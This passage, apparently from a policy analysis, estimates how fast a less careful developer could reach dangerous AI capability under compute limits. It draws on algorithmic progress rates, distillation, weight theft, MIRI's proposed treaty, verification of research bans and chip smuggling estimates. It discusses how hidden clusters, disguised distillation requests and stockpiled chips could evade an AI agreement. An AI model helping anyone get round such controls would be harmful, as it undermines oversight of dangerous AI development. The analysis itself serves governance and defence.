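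If algorithms improve 3-fold a year and chips 1.37-fold, the cost of a given ability should fall about 4.1-fold a year. Costs fell more slowly than this in three cases where old models were rebuilt cheaply. ImageNet training costs fell about 3.8-fold a year from 2017 to 2021. In 2022, Mosaic claimed to match OpenAI's GPT-3 for a tenth of its 2020 price, a fall of 3.2-fold a year. Byrnes describes nanochat, a program that matches the 2019 model GPT-2 for $73, where OpenAI had spent about $43,000. That is a 600-fold fall in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, a follower with a hundredth of the original budget would have waited five years to match the model.

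The fall looks far faster when recent models are compared with Grok 4, probably because Grok 4 got unusually little ability from its compute. Kimi K2.5 needed one-eightieth of the compute less than seven months later, which would imply an improvement of more than 1,800-fold a year. That is implausibly fast for algorithmic progress. Epoch AI found a similarly implausible rate when it compared Grok 4 with GPT-5, which came out a month later and used about a fifth of the compute.

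Distillation also makes followers look efficient, because researchers usually count only the compute used to train the new model and not the compute used for the stronger model it learned from. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of an earlier model's abilities for 3 per cent of its training compute. A follower that can copy a stronger model does need less compute, but only for abilities that the stronger model already has. The rates of ten- to 60-fold are therefore most relevant when the leader sells or publishes a model with the dangerous ability. Without such a model to learn from, a rate of roughly two- to fourfold seems more realistic, and a follower with a hundredth of the compute it needs would wait about three to five years.

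### Do small developers get the same gains?

The formula gives every developer the same saving from a better algorithm, whatever the size of its training run. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), using small language models of up to 29 million parameters. They removed modern components and measured how much more compute a model needed to perform equally well. Together, the improvements they tested cut the compute needed only 7.9-fold compared with an LSTM, the design that the Transformer replaced. Adding published estimates for improvements they had not tested brought the total to about 76-fold. Ho and colleagues' rate implies a reduction of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

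Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and Transformers at several sizes, and the Transformer's advantage grew with the size of the run. It needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of performance, and a twenty-ninth to reach a better one. If that trend continues up to 1.3×10^22 FLOP, their figure for a 2023 compute budget, switching to early Transformers cuts the compute needed 352-fold. They estimate that the total reduction at that scale is about 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88 per cent of it comes from two changes that matter more in larger runs: the switch to Transformers, and a later correction to how developers divide compute between model size and training data.

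At 10^16 FLOP, they estimate that these improvements together reduce the computing power needed by a factor of perhaps 20, less than the 32-fold improvement in chips over a decade under Moore's law. A developer limited to that much compute would have gained only about a third in algorithmic efficiency each year. At that rate, the formula gives a wait of between seven and eight years instead of 3.3.

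However, 10^16 FLOP is tiny. One H100 running at 40 per cent of its peak rate performs that many operations in 25 seconds. A company or state that can afford 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP is already well above the 2023 budget in the study, so it gets most of the large-scale gains. The result is more reassuring about hobbyists, because it suggests that the compute needed for a dangerous ability won't fall at the same rate all the way down to what a desktop computer can supply.

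It also suggests that part of the measured progress came from leaders building larger computers, not from new discoveries. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever-larger models with the same modern design. The series seems to improve by 63 per cent a year when measured against an LSTM, but not at all when measured against an ordinary Transformer. If governments stopped training runs from growing, this kind of progress would stop even if research continued, which makes Rahman's lower rate of 1.5 more plausible.

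Several things weaken this conclusion. The experiments used less than 10^18 FLOP, so Gundlach and colleagues had to extrapolate their results across about five orders of magnitude. They did not experiment with better data, and their study stops in 2023, before developers began training models to reason at length. Epoch AI thinks improved data explains recent progress better than scale does, because abilities improved over a year in which training compute grew little. Ho and colleagues had looked in their own data for an advantage that grows with scale and found it negligible.

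In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) accept that past progress favoured large runs. In their extreme case, better algorithms don't help a developer whose training compute is too small to use them. But they suggest that researchers may have found methods suited to large runs because the runs kept growing. Under a limit on compute, researchers would have good reason to look for methods that work well in small runs, though nobody has tested how much they would find.

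### The cost of running a model

A follower needs chips to run a model as well as to train it, and the chips for running it matter more now that models reason at length before answering. According to Gundlach and colleagues, one estimate is that this reasoning improves models as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute would, but makes each answer much more expensive. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that testing a leading model on a single benchmark can cost thousands of dollars.

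A follower with one hard problem to solve, such as designing a weapon, can train a smaller model and let it think for longer. This helps less if the follower wants to run thousands of copies at once, for example to attack many targets or automate AI research. In Tadepalli's model, the chips available for running AI systems determine how many automated researchers a developer has, and automating more kinds of research task does not make up for having too few researchers.

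The waiting-time formula also applies to the computing power needed to run a model. Tadepalli estimates that the compute needed to reach a fixed score on graduate-level science questions falls 3.2-fold a year, after removing the effect of cheaper chips. At that rate, a follower with a hundredth of the chips it needs to run a model at full scale would wait about four years. Stealing or downloading the model would remove the wait to train it, but not the wait to run it at full scale.

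### Routes that need little computing power

Some dangerous systems may never need a large training run. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, took only about 10^20 FLOP to train, a thousandth of what GPT-3 took. One H100 chip running at 40 per cent of its peak rate could do that much computation in three days. AlphaFold is a scientific tool, but they warn that a similarly small model that predicts how viral proteins interact with their hosts could help somebody make a biological weapon. Developers of such systems are more likely to be limited by data and biological skill than by computing power.

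A more radical possibility is a new method that needs little compute even for general intelligence. Byrnes expects that language models will eventually be replaced by something closer to how the brain learns. It would not depend on huge collections of human text and, if programmed efficiently, would need very little compute to go from knowing nothing to AGI. The main reason to think such a method exists is that children learn to talk and reason from a tiny fraction of the trillions of words in a modern training set. Byrnes has written that once the method is known, tens of thousands of actors around the world could probably train superintelligence from scratch.

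In the formula, such a discovery would cut C all at once rather than raise the yearly rate a. C might fall below K, and then anyone who knew the method would have no wait at all. We cannot predict from past rates of progress when that might happen.

Byrnes also argues from the history of language models that researchers quickly get close to the best efficiency a given approach allows. If so, a new approach would not need decades of refinement to work with little computing power, and the leaders would have little time to react.

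The best evidence against a revolutionary method that needs little computing power comes from Gundlach and colleagues. The largest gain they found came from a new design, the Transformer, but most of its advantage appeared only in large runs. They add that such discoveries may look modest in small experiments, so a researcher with a few chips could find one and fail to notice. A method that made a large difference even in small runs would have to break that pattern. The brain is evidence that such a method may be possible, but not that anyone is close to finding it, and estimates of the chance that someone will find it in a given year are mostly opinion.

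### What a fixed limit on compute can do

MIRI researchers have made the most detailed proposal for a limit on training compute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. A companion text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, would also ban using more than 10^23 FLOP to further train an existing model, which would restrict anyone trying to improve a public model.

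Scher and colleagues chose low numbers because nobody knows how much training compute a dangerous system needs, and setting the limit too high could be disastrous. The limit is somewhat below what strong models of 2025 used. Scher and colleagues put training compute at about 4×10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and 5×10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B.

The draft treaty also requires any group of connected chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents to be in a declared, monitored building. According to the draft, 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and individuals rarely own so many, so the rule would affect few of them. This limit is twice the number that MIRI's leaders called clearly safe in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, though the draft describes 16 as probably still safe for some time.

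The limits on unregistered clusters and on training compute are fairly consistent with each other. Sixteen H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak rate perform 10^22 operations in 18 days, but need five years to reach 10^24, where the ban begins. At today's rates of progress, a five-year run would be pointless because a developer who started later with better chips and algorithms would finish first. Parshall calculates that the longest run worth starting today is about four and a half months. Under the slower, restricted rates it is about two years, in which 16 H100s could perform about 4×10^23 operations. Slower progress therefore makes long runs on small clusters more worthwhile, but a single unregistered cluster would still not reach the banned amount.

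A fixed limit on training compute becomes weaker as algorithms improve, because a run of 10^24 FLOP produces a better model every year. If Grok 4 took 5×10^26 FLOP to train and the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, a run at a 10^24 FLOP limit would match Grok 4 about 5.7 years after its release. At tenfold a year it would take 2.7 years, and at 1.5-fold about 15. Scher and colleagues accept that models trained at the limit could be much more capable by the time an agreement takes effect, so their proposed agreement would also ban research into better algorithms.

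The cluster limit weakens more slowly. It is set in computing capacity, not money, so better chips don't raise it, but they make it cheaper to reach. If chips keep improving 1.37-fold a year, 16 H100-equivalents would cost about $100,000 after five years, and more individuals could own them.

The draft treaty lets officials lower both limits. In an emergency, the head of its proposed agency could change them immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the agency's executive council approved it. To keep the best legal model from becoming more capable, officials would have to divide the training limit by the factor *a* each year. If *a* is 3, the limit would fall from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP in a little over four years. If *a* is 1.5, the same reduction would take more than eleven years. Once the limit reached 10^22 FLOP, an unregistered cluster of 16 H100s could perform a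 banned training run in less than three weeks.

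## How much do skill, secrecy and theft matter?

A limit on training compute does not stop better methods from spreading through papers, hired staff, distillation or theft. How long a follower needs to catch up depends on which of these routes stay open and how much of their knowledge the leaders don't publish.

### What a paper leaves out

A published paper can pass on a model's architecture (how its parts fit together), the mathematics of its training and the settings that worked. A skilled follower can make good use of this information. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 17 innovations used in DeepSeek-V3, only five of which DeepSeek developed. According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), DeepSeek trained the model in 2.8 million chip-hours. Meta used 30.8 million chip-hours, on better chips, to train a version of Llama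 3.1 that performed no better. Some observers doubt DeepSeek's figure.

Other knowledge is harder to write down, such as how to keep thousands of chips working together for months, which engineers learn from experience. Developers also publish few of their data pipelines (the software that collects, filters and generates training text) or training environments (simulated tasks where a model practises and receives a score). They know which promising ideas failed, but seldom report those failures in papers.

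Combining published ideas takes skill. When Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the gains from improvements they had tested separately, the total came to a 21.7-fold saving in compute, but a model with all the improvements together achieved only a 7.9-fold saving. A follower who combines improvements from papers will therefore gain less than the published results suggest, and has to run experiments to find out which ones work together.

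Those experiments use a lot of chips. Epoch AI found that final training runs took a minority of the compute at MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies behind the frontier. In theory, a company that learns from the leaders can skip many experiments and use more of its compute for the final run. MiniMax's spending fits this theory, but Z.ai's does not.

### How long it took to copy GPT-3

OpenAI described GPT-3 in a paper in May 2020 but kept the model private. According to Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Rethink Priorities, 2022), DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, within seven months, but the first successful replication of GPT-3 itself, Meta's OPT-175B, came out after 23 months. EleutherAI, an independent group of researchers, had also tried to replicate it and failed.

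DeepMind and Google already had the chips, data and engineers to build a model like GPT-3, but Cottier concludes that they didn't build one sooner because they didn't see how useful it would be. Google took about 18 months to surpass GPT-3, and Cottier thinks it was slower than DeepMind because it had focused less on large language models. For everybody else, the main obstacle was the cost of compute, followed by finding experienced people. Data and ideas were minor obstacles because data was cheap and most of the ideas were public.

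Meta's project took a core team of 11 only about 78 days, so most of the 23 months passed before the work began. An actor that already has the chips, people and motive could move much faster than the historical delay suggests.

Cottier also estimated how far money can replace skill. In 2022, a team with a total compute budget of about $2 million could afford almost no mistakes, and only the top three to seven laboratories had the necessary staff and hardware. A team with $10 million could afford failed runs and less efficient training, and would need only about four people with two years of relevant experience between them. Even so, Cottier was 85 per cent confident that no university, very small company, independent group or state laboratory had publicly built a comparable model alone.

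Secrecy might have slowed other developers. Rethink Priorities estimates that if OpenAI had published neither GPT-3 nor the research on scaling behind it, another developer would have made one of the two discoveries about six months later, with a range of one to 18 months. OpenAI did delay its GPT-3 paper by about four months, and DeepMind delayed its Gopher paper by nine. Cottier thinks both delays probably slowed the spread of such models. But publicity about what GPT-3 could do sped up imitation more than anything else, so a developer that hides its method while advertising the result loses some of the benefit of secrecy.

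GPT-3 is a single case from a period when laboratories published much more. Leaders have since become more secretive, but by most methods the lags measured in 2026 do not exceed DeepMind's seven months. Followers now have more money and expect large models to be worth the investment, which seems to have made up for the loss of published detail.

### How many people matter

Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. They reached this figure by adding up the 2,708 contributors named in reports on six model families and allowing for companies such as Anthropic and xAI that do not publish usable lists. They believe a much smaller group, probably in the hundreds, is critical to frontier development. David Luan, who then ran Amazon's AGI laboratory, said in 2025 that fewer than 150 people could be trusted with "a giant dollar amount of compute" to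 build a frontier model.

Aaron Scher, that MIRI proposal's lead author, has guessed that algorithms would improve at perhaps a third of today's rate if the top 500 researchers stopped working on frontier AI. Scher calls this an uncertain gut estimate. If algorithms now improve threefold a year, a third of that pace is about 1.4-fold a year. If chips kept improving as they do now, a follower with a hundredth of the compute it needs would then wait nearly seven years, instead of 3.3, before it had enough.

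A single follower needs far fewer than 5,000 people. The DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 reports list 199 and 168 contributors, respectively. Both teams could draw on a large body of outside research, and a team of that size without it would be slower. But a state that wanted 200 capable people would need to recruit or retrain only about 4 per cent as many as the top companies employ, and China already has several such teams.

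### How much research needs many chips

Barnett tested how far the search for better algorithms depends on chips, using 36 pre-training innovations from Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett estimated the total computation in the original paper's experiments and the speed of the hardware the researchers used.

Many of the innovations required very little computing power. The experiments in the original Transformer paper took about 4×10^19 FLOP on one machine, whose eight chips together were less than a tenth as fast as one H100. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no computation, because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics and researchers could check them without training a full model. Some of these still needed a big cluster for a short time. ZeRO, for example, a method for spreading a model across many chips, used hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s.

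About half of the innovations would have been possible with eight H100s. Scher reads the same data as showing that about two-thirds used less than the computing speed of 16 H100s, and that about two-thirds used less than 10^22 FLOP. MIRI's proposed agreement would start to monitor clusters and training runs at those levels, so its chip limits alone would have stopped only about a third of this research. Barnett also concludes that American export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival states. Barnett works at MIRI, which favours limits on chips, so this finding is inconvenient for MIRI.

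Published papers leave out failed experiments, earlier work that an idea built on, and later tests at larger scale, so the true amount of compute used was higher. Barnett also left out the secret methods of closed laboratories and everything developers do after pre-training, including the reinforcement learning that taught recent models to reason. But the researchers in the data had plenty of chips and little reason to use them sparingly. Under a strict limit, they would probably have found ways to test their ideas with less compute.

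The computation required has also grown, by about 2.5-fold a year among innovations that needed more than a negligible amount. If that continues, the typical innovation in 2028 will need 10^24 FLOP, and the typical cluster will have about 1,000 H100s. A limit on chips would then stop much more research, unless the growth reflects how much computation researchers had available rather than how much they needed.

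Finding an idea is also easier than knowing that it works. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites industry reports that many ideas look good in small experiments and then disappoint in large ones. Gundlach and colleagues showed that the Transformer's advantage grew with the size of the run. A hidden team with 16 H100s could produce a long list of candidate ideas but would have trouble telling which would matter in a model a thousand times larger.

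Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from OpenAI and Google, which have plenty of compute. It suggests talent is part of the reason. Early-career researchers earn about twice as much at OpenAI and Anthropic as at DeepSeek, after adjusting for prices, and most Chinese researchers who move to American institutions stay. Having more chips can therefore help a lab make even discoveries that need few chips, because it attracts good researchers.

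### Hiring and distillation

Hiring is the most direct way to get unpublished knowledge. A new employee can tell a follower which of ten plausible methods the leader chose, so the follower doesn't have to test the other nine. Scher notes that algorithmic secrets are hard to protect because they are often small pieces of knowledge. One hire might save weeks or many months, depending on what the person knows and whether the follower has the chips to use it. The knowledge also goes out of date quickly if the leader keeps working.

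Distillation copies what a model does without revealing how its developer built it. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that developers who use it usually collect the stronger model's answers through its paid interface. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a small example. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them, and ended up with 10,750 examples for further training one of Alibaba's models.

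The American government says Chinese companies use distillation on an industrial scale. In September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of doing this since late 2024 (Stan, 2026, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). The agencies said the companies had disguised their requests by sending them through many routes, and had bought premium subscriptions in bulk for teams of developers to share. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy.

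China's foreign ministry told the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" and credited China's progress to self-reliance, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). In private talks in July, Chinese officials had instead defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against theft of intellectual property. Also in July, China's commerce ministry said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026). Distillation is not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using it to build competing models.

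Sources also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models catch up. An American official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation is the main reason they have closed much of the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) supports the second view, arguing that training on a stronger model's answers gives a new model a very good start at reasoning, but that losing those answers would not massively hamper Chinese laboratories.

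Some followers depend on distillation more than others. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that independent labs do it because they lack good data, while labs inside large technology companies can use data from their sister businesses. The September accusation also named Alibaba, so labs with such data apparently may still distill.

The White House claimed in an April 2026 memorandum that models distilled in this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Lebovic (2026) replied in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this is no longer always true, citing the hacking ability of Z.ai's GLM-5.1 as a counterexample. A follower can add its own training after the distillation, so its model can surpass the original.

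Distillation probably saves a follower a few months. If Anthropic's filters did limit Kimi K3's hacking ability, Moonshot made up the loss in less than four months, but being unable to distil in any subject would delay a follower longer. The measured lags show no agreed trend, so they do not establish how much time distillation saves. If a leader keeps its most dangerous model private, followers cannot distil it.

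### Stealing the model

Theft can get around that. A model's weights, or parameters, are stored as a file, and a trillion of them at one byte each would fit on a portable drive. Anyone who copies the file has the leader's model, so the lag for that model falls to almost nothing. A rival six months behind would save six months, and a state with no serious programme of its own could save years. A thief who took an unreleased model would have it before the leader's own customers. Scher thinks company security is unlikely to withstand an attack by a well-resourced state.

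The thief still needs chips to run the model and people who can set it up. For models like GPT-3, this was easier than developing the model. Rethink Priorities estimated that one copy of BLOOM, a public model of similar size, cost $240 a day to run on rented chips, and that a very good computer science graduate could set it up in three months. The largest plausible deployment would have cost about a fifth as much as developing such a model. Today's models cost more to run, so a small group with stolen weights might be able to run a few copies but not thousands.

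The thief also lacks what the leader would use to build the next model, including the data, training environments, code and records of failed experiments. A stolen model has no lag at first, but it falls behind as the leader builds better ones. It is still very useful for training other models. A company that sells access can filter answers and close suspicious accounts, but nobody can do that to a copy on the thief's own chips. The thief can also see the probability the model gives to every possible next word, which carries more information than the answer alone.

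Insiders can also steal engineering knowledge. American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with taking more than 1,000 confidential files between May 2022 and May 2023 while secretly working for two Chinese companies. According to The Cipher Brief, the files are believed to have covered Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together. Google detected unauthorised uploads in December 2023, about 19 months after the alleged copying began. Ding pleaded not guilty, and the trial opened in January 2026. Unlike stolen weights, which lose value from the first day, files like these would help a follower train its own models for years.

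### Can AI systems replace the missing researchers?

A follower short of experienced staff can already use AI systems to write code, find faults in a training run and summarise the literature. It doesn't need a leader's permission, because the best open-weight models are only months behind the frontier. These systems help weak teams most with the ordinary engineering that stopped small groups from copying GPT-3.

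A model that has learned from public text helps less with the leaders' unpublished knowledge. It has no record of a rival's failed experiments and must rediscover the results by running its own, which takes chips. Scher says it is not publicly established how far a shortage of compute holds back frontier research, and studies of automated research disagree. If compute is the main constraint, a follower with a thousand AI researchers and few chips will be unable to test most of their ideas.

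More broadly, Scher argues that a secret project needs both experts and compute today, but will need only compute once AI systems can do the research. The number of critical researchers would then be a poor guide to who can build a dangerous system. Theft and open release would also become more serious, because a stolen or openly released model could do the research needed to improve it. Leading developers would have the same help on more chips, so it is unclear whether the lag would shrink or grow.

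### Could anyone verify a ban on research?

MIRI's proposed restrictions on algorithm research would also cover research on better AI chips, but work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal. Scher and colleagues suggest interviewing researchers who used to do restricted work, tracking their employment, and placing American and Chinese auditors inside high-risk organisations. They cite the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs.

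Scher later catalogued 28 possible methods. They seem most likely to work on companies that inspectors already know about. AI systems could screen a company's code for forbidden research and report only suspected violations, which would protect its other secrets. Auditors could work on site full time, as American inspectors have done at every nuclear power plant since 1978. Someone would still have to decide which projects count as forbidden, and Scher admits it is hard to predict where a piece of research will lead.

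Secret research is much harder to find. Scher knows of no method that could reliably detect every cluster of about eight H100s, which was enough for half of the innovations Barnett studied. Whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work would probably do most to expose hidden teams. One model for rewarding informants is the American securities regulator, which pays them 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

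Inspectors could also make secret discoveries less useful. Under Scher's scheme, anyone training a model on a large registered cluster would submit the code, and inspectors would look for unfamiliar methods. A hidden team that found a better algorithm would therefore need its own large secret cluster to test it at full size without exposing itself.

A ban could slow research even if some people evaded it, because most researchers want to work legally and investors would withdraw. Scher guesses that total effort on frontier research would fall to 1 to 10 per cent of its former level, but calls the figure speculative. If progress fell in proportion and chips kept improving at today's rate, the follower with a hundredth of the compute it needs would wait 11 to 14 years. Progress would probably fall by less than effort, because those who carried on would try the most promising ideas first.

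These measures work better while people do the research. Inspectors can interview a few thousand specialists, but a capable model can run in many copies, and small models fit on consumer hardware. Scher therefore suggests preventing the development and spread of models that can automate AI research, for instance by limiting computer code to 5 per cent of training data. This would not affect models that people have already downloaded. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, because their owners could use them both to run AI systems that generate ideas and to test those ideas.

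## How many chips could a less careful actor gather or hide?

Advanced chips are easier to count than ideas or skilled people because so few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes nearly all of the most advanced processors, and three companies make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that inspectors could therefore follow every new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten also think that nobody could secretly build a factory for frontier AI chips today. China makes AI chips openly, but almost any other follower would have to buy, rent, steal or hide chips that somebody else made.

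### China's legal purchases

China had just under 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, judging by the figures in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). That is about a tenth of the world's stock. Roughly 1.2 million came from legal imports and Chinese factories, and the rest were smuggled.

US rules on which chips China can legally import have changed repeatedly. The US introduced controls in October 2022 and tightened them a year later. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with the tighter rules, and China bought almost $18 billion worth before the US restricted that chip too, in April 2025. The US relented in July, but China then limited H20 imports.

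In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers, with a quarter of the proceeds going to the US government. According to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026), a rule issued in January 2026 let officials consider export applications case by case. The rule also capped sales. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that the cap would allow about 900,000 H200-equivalents, according to *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips*.

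Nvidia seems to have sold far fewer. In the quarter to 25 October 2026, it sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper family, which includes the H200. At about $25,000 each, that would be just under 100,000 chips. According to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), Nvidia's interim chief executive announced in November that these shipments had stopped, but did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. The US government had issued new export rules the day before, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

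Chinese companies have also rented Nvidia chips abroad, which American rules generally still allowed in April 2026. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026) describes a rule meant to end this. Udinmwen's *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (2026) reported that Nvidia had told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51 per cent of their revenue outside China. Counts of chips inside China leave out those rented abroad, so they understate the computing power Chinese developers have been using.

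A change of policy could quickly make all these figures out of date. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, estimates that if the United States exported three million H200s to China in 2026, China would gain more computing power than its own factories could produce until 2028 or 2029.

### What China can make itself

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce 1.5 million of them in 2026, equivalent to about 880,000 Nvidia H100s. Nvidia should produce about 23 million H100-equivalents that year, so Huawei's output would be less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's. Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950, performs about half as many 8-bit operations a second as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. The difference is probably larger in practice, because Huawei's software is less mature and leaves more of the chip idle.

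The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which keeps a processor supplied with data. About a third of Huawei's 2026 chips use foreign memory that it stockpiled or obtained through smuggling, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. Huawei's leading 2025 chip also contained processors made by TSMC. If Huawei could use only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output might stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

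A strict embargo would therefore reduce China's production as well as its imports, but the remaining supply could still matter. One per cent of Nvidia's 2026 output is 230,000 H100-equivalents a year, more than twice the 100,000 H100s that could train a model like Grok 4 in five months. This is far too little to compete with the American companies at their current pace, but it could be enough for a project that had years to work while everyone else had stopped.

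China's largest sites are also much smaller than America's. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, with about 81,000 H100-equivalents. In November, Epoch AI estimated that the site had about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, which is the largest in the world. Epoch AI expects the Huawei site to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

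### How many chips have smugglers brought in?

Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the top of that range, most of China's AI computing power would come from smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways and combined the results.

One way to estimate the number is to count chips diverted from the legal supply chain. The cases Epoch AI collected from indictments and news investigations add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up most of this total. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware, though the indictment explicitly states only that $510 million worth reached China. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that reportedly imported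 about 50,000 more chips than Nvidia found in its data centres. Courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations.

Epoch AI then reduced the total to allow for false or exaggerated claims, and increased it to allow for undiscovered smuggling. It assumed that investigators had found about a quarter of all diverted chips, though the share could be anywhere from 10 to 80 per cent. The resulting median estimate is 530,000 H100-equivalents.

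The other method starts with sellers inside China, where selling these chips is legal. Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of sellers, between 38 and 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each might sell in a year, from about 200 to 12,000. It then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports, which gave a median of 700,000. The evidence for a sizeable market is fairly good. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese websites without searching exhaustively.

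The two results are close, but both depend heavily on guesses. The estimate based on diverted chips depends most on the detection rate, which Epoch AI chose partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Other researchers' estimates provide little independent support. ChinaTalk's figure of 452,000 H100-equivalents builds on an earlier CNAS estimate, and Epoch AI used part of the same CNAS model for its count of sellers.

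Public records show very little of this trade. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, traced restricted Nvidia chips to China through university purchases and through trade in Southeast Asia and India. It found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought 56 chips for $1.7 million over about six months. It also found 50 shipments worth $13.4 million between 2023 and 2025. At $25,000 a chip, the total would be about 600 chips, roughly a thousandth of Epoch AI's median estimate. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade. It also found that Megaspeed has a complicated ownership structure that may have Chinese ties.

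The American government may know more. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* expresses the hope that the government keeps a credible secret estimate, and argues that the government needs cloud companies to identify their customers.

By Epoch AI's figures, smuggling tripled from about 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to about 480,000 in 2025. The temporary H20 restrictions caused some of that growth by pushing buyers towards the black market. The end of licensed H200 sales could have the same effect, although prosecutors have since disrupted several of the largest smuggling operations.

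### Chips hidden before an agreement

A state that planned to break an agreement could set chips aside before signing it. Three estimates of how many might stay hidden range from 10,000 to nearly 3 million H100-equivalents.

Scher, at MIRI, guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring under MIRI's proposed agreement. These could include chips hidden in advance, or gaming chips bought in bulk and modified. Scher stresses that nobody knows the true number.

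In Plan A, a scenario published in July 2026, the United States and China agree to control AI development together. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated with 80 per cent confidence that China could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power in this scenario without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The estimate assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the agreement and that both governments are competent. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author contributed to the scenario, explains that governments would find the other 98.5 per cent or so by looking for very large data centres and following manufacturers' sales records.

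Koopmanschap and Barten instead calculate a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. Of about 20.2 million H100-equivalents in the world, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China in general and 3.4 million to other owners, some of them unknown. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that investigators could trace many of these 4.5 million too, which would leave around a million unaccounted for.

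| Source | What the estimate covers | H100-equivalents | Share of world stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher | Chips that escape monitoring under an agreement | 10,000–500,000 | 0.05–2.5% of 20 million |
| AI Futures Project | Chips China could divert in a year without clear evidence | 200,000–2.8 million | 0.1–1.4% of 200 million |
| Koopmanschap and Barten | All chips whose owners nobody can trace | About 1 million | About 5% of 20 million |

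Much of the disagreement comes from the size of the world's chip stock. The AI Futures Project's scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents by the start of 2029, ten times as many as at the end of 2025. Its percentages would give 20,000 to 280,000 H100-equivalents if applied to the 2025 stock, well within Scher's range. A later agreement would therefore leave more hidden chips even if inspectors were equally good at finding them.

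The estimates also treat discovery differently. Scher's is a guess at how many chips would remain hidden after inspections. The AI Futures Project's median of 1.5 million H100-equivalents does not account for the chance that someone finds the chips later, and one branch of its scenario assumes a smaller hidden project with about 500,000.

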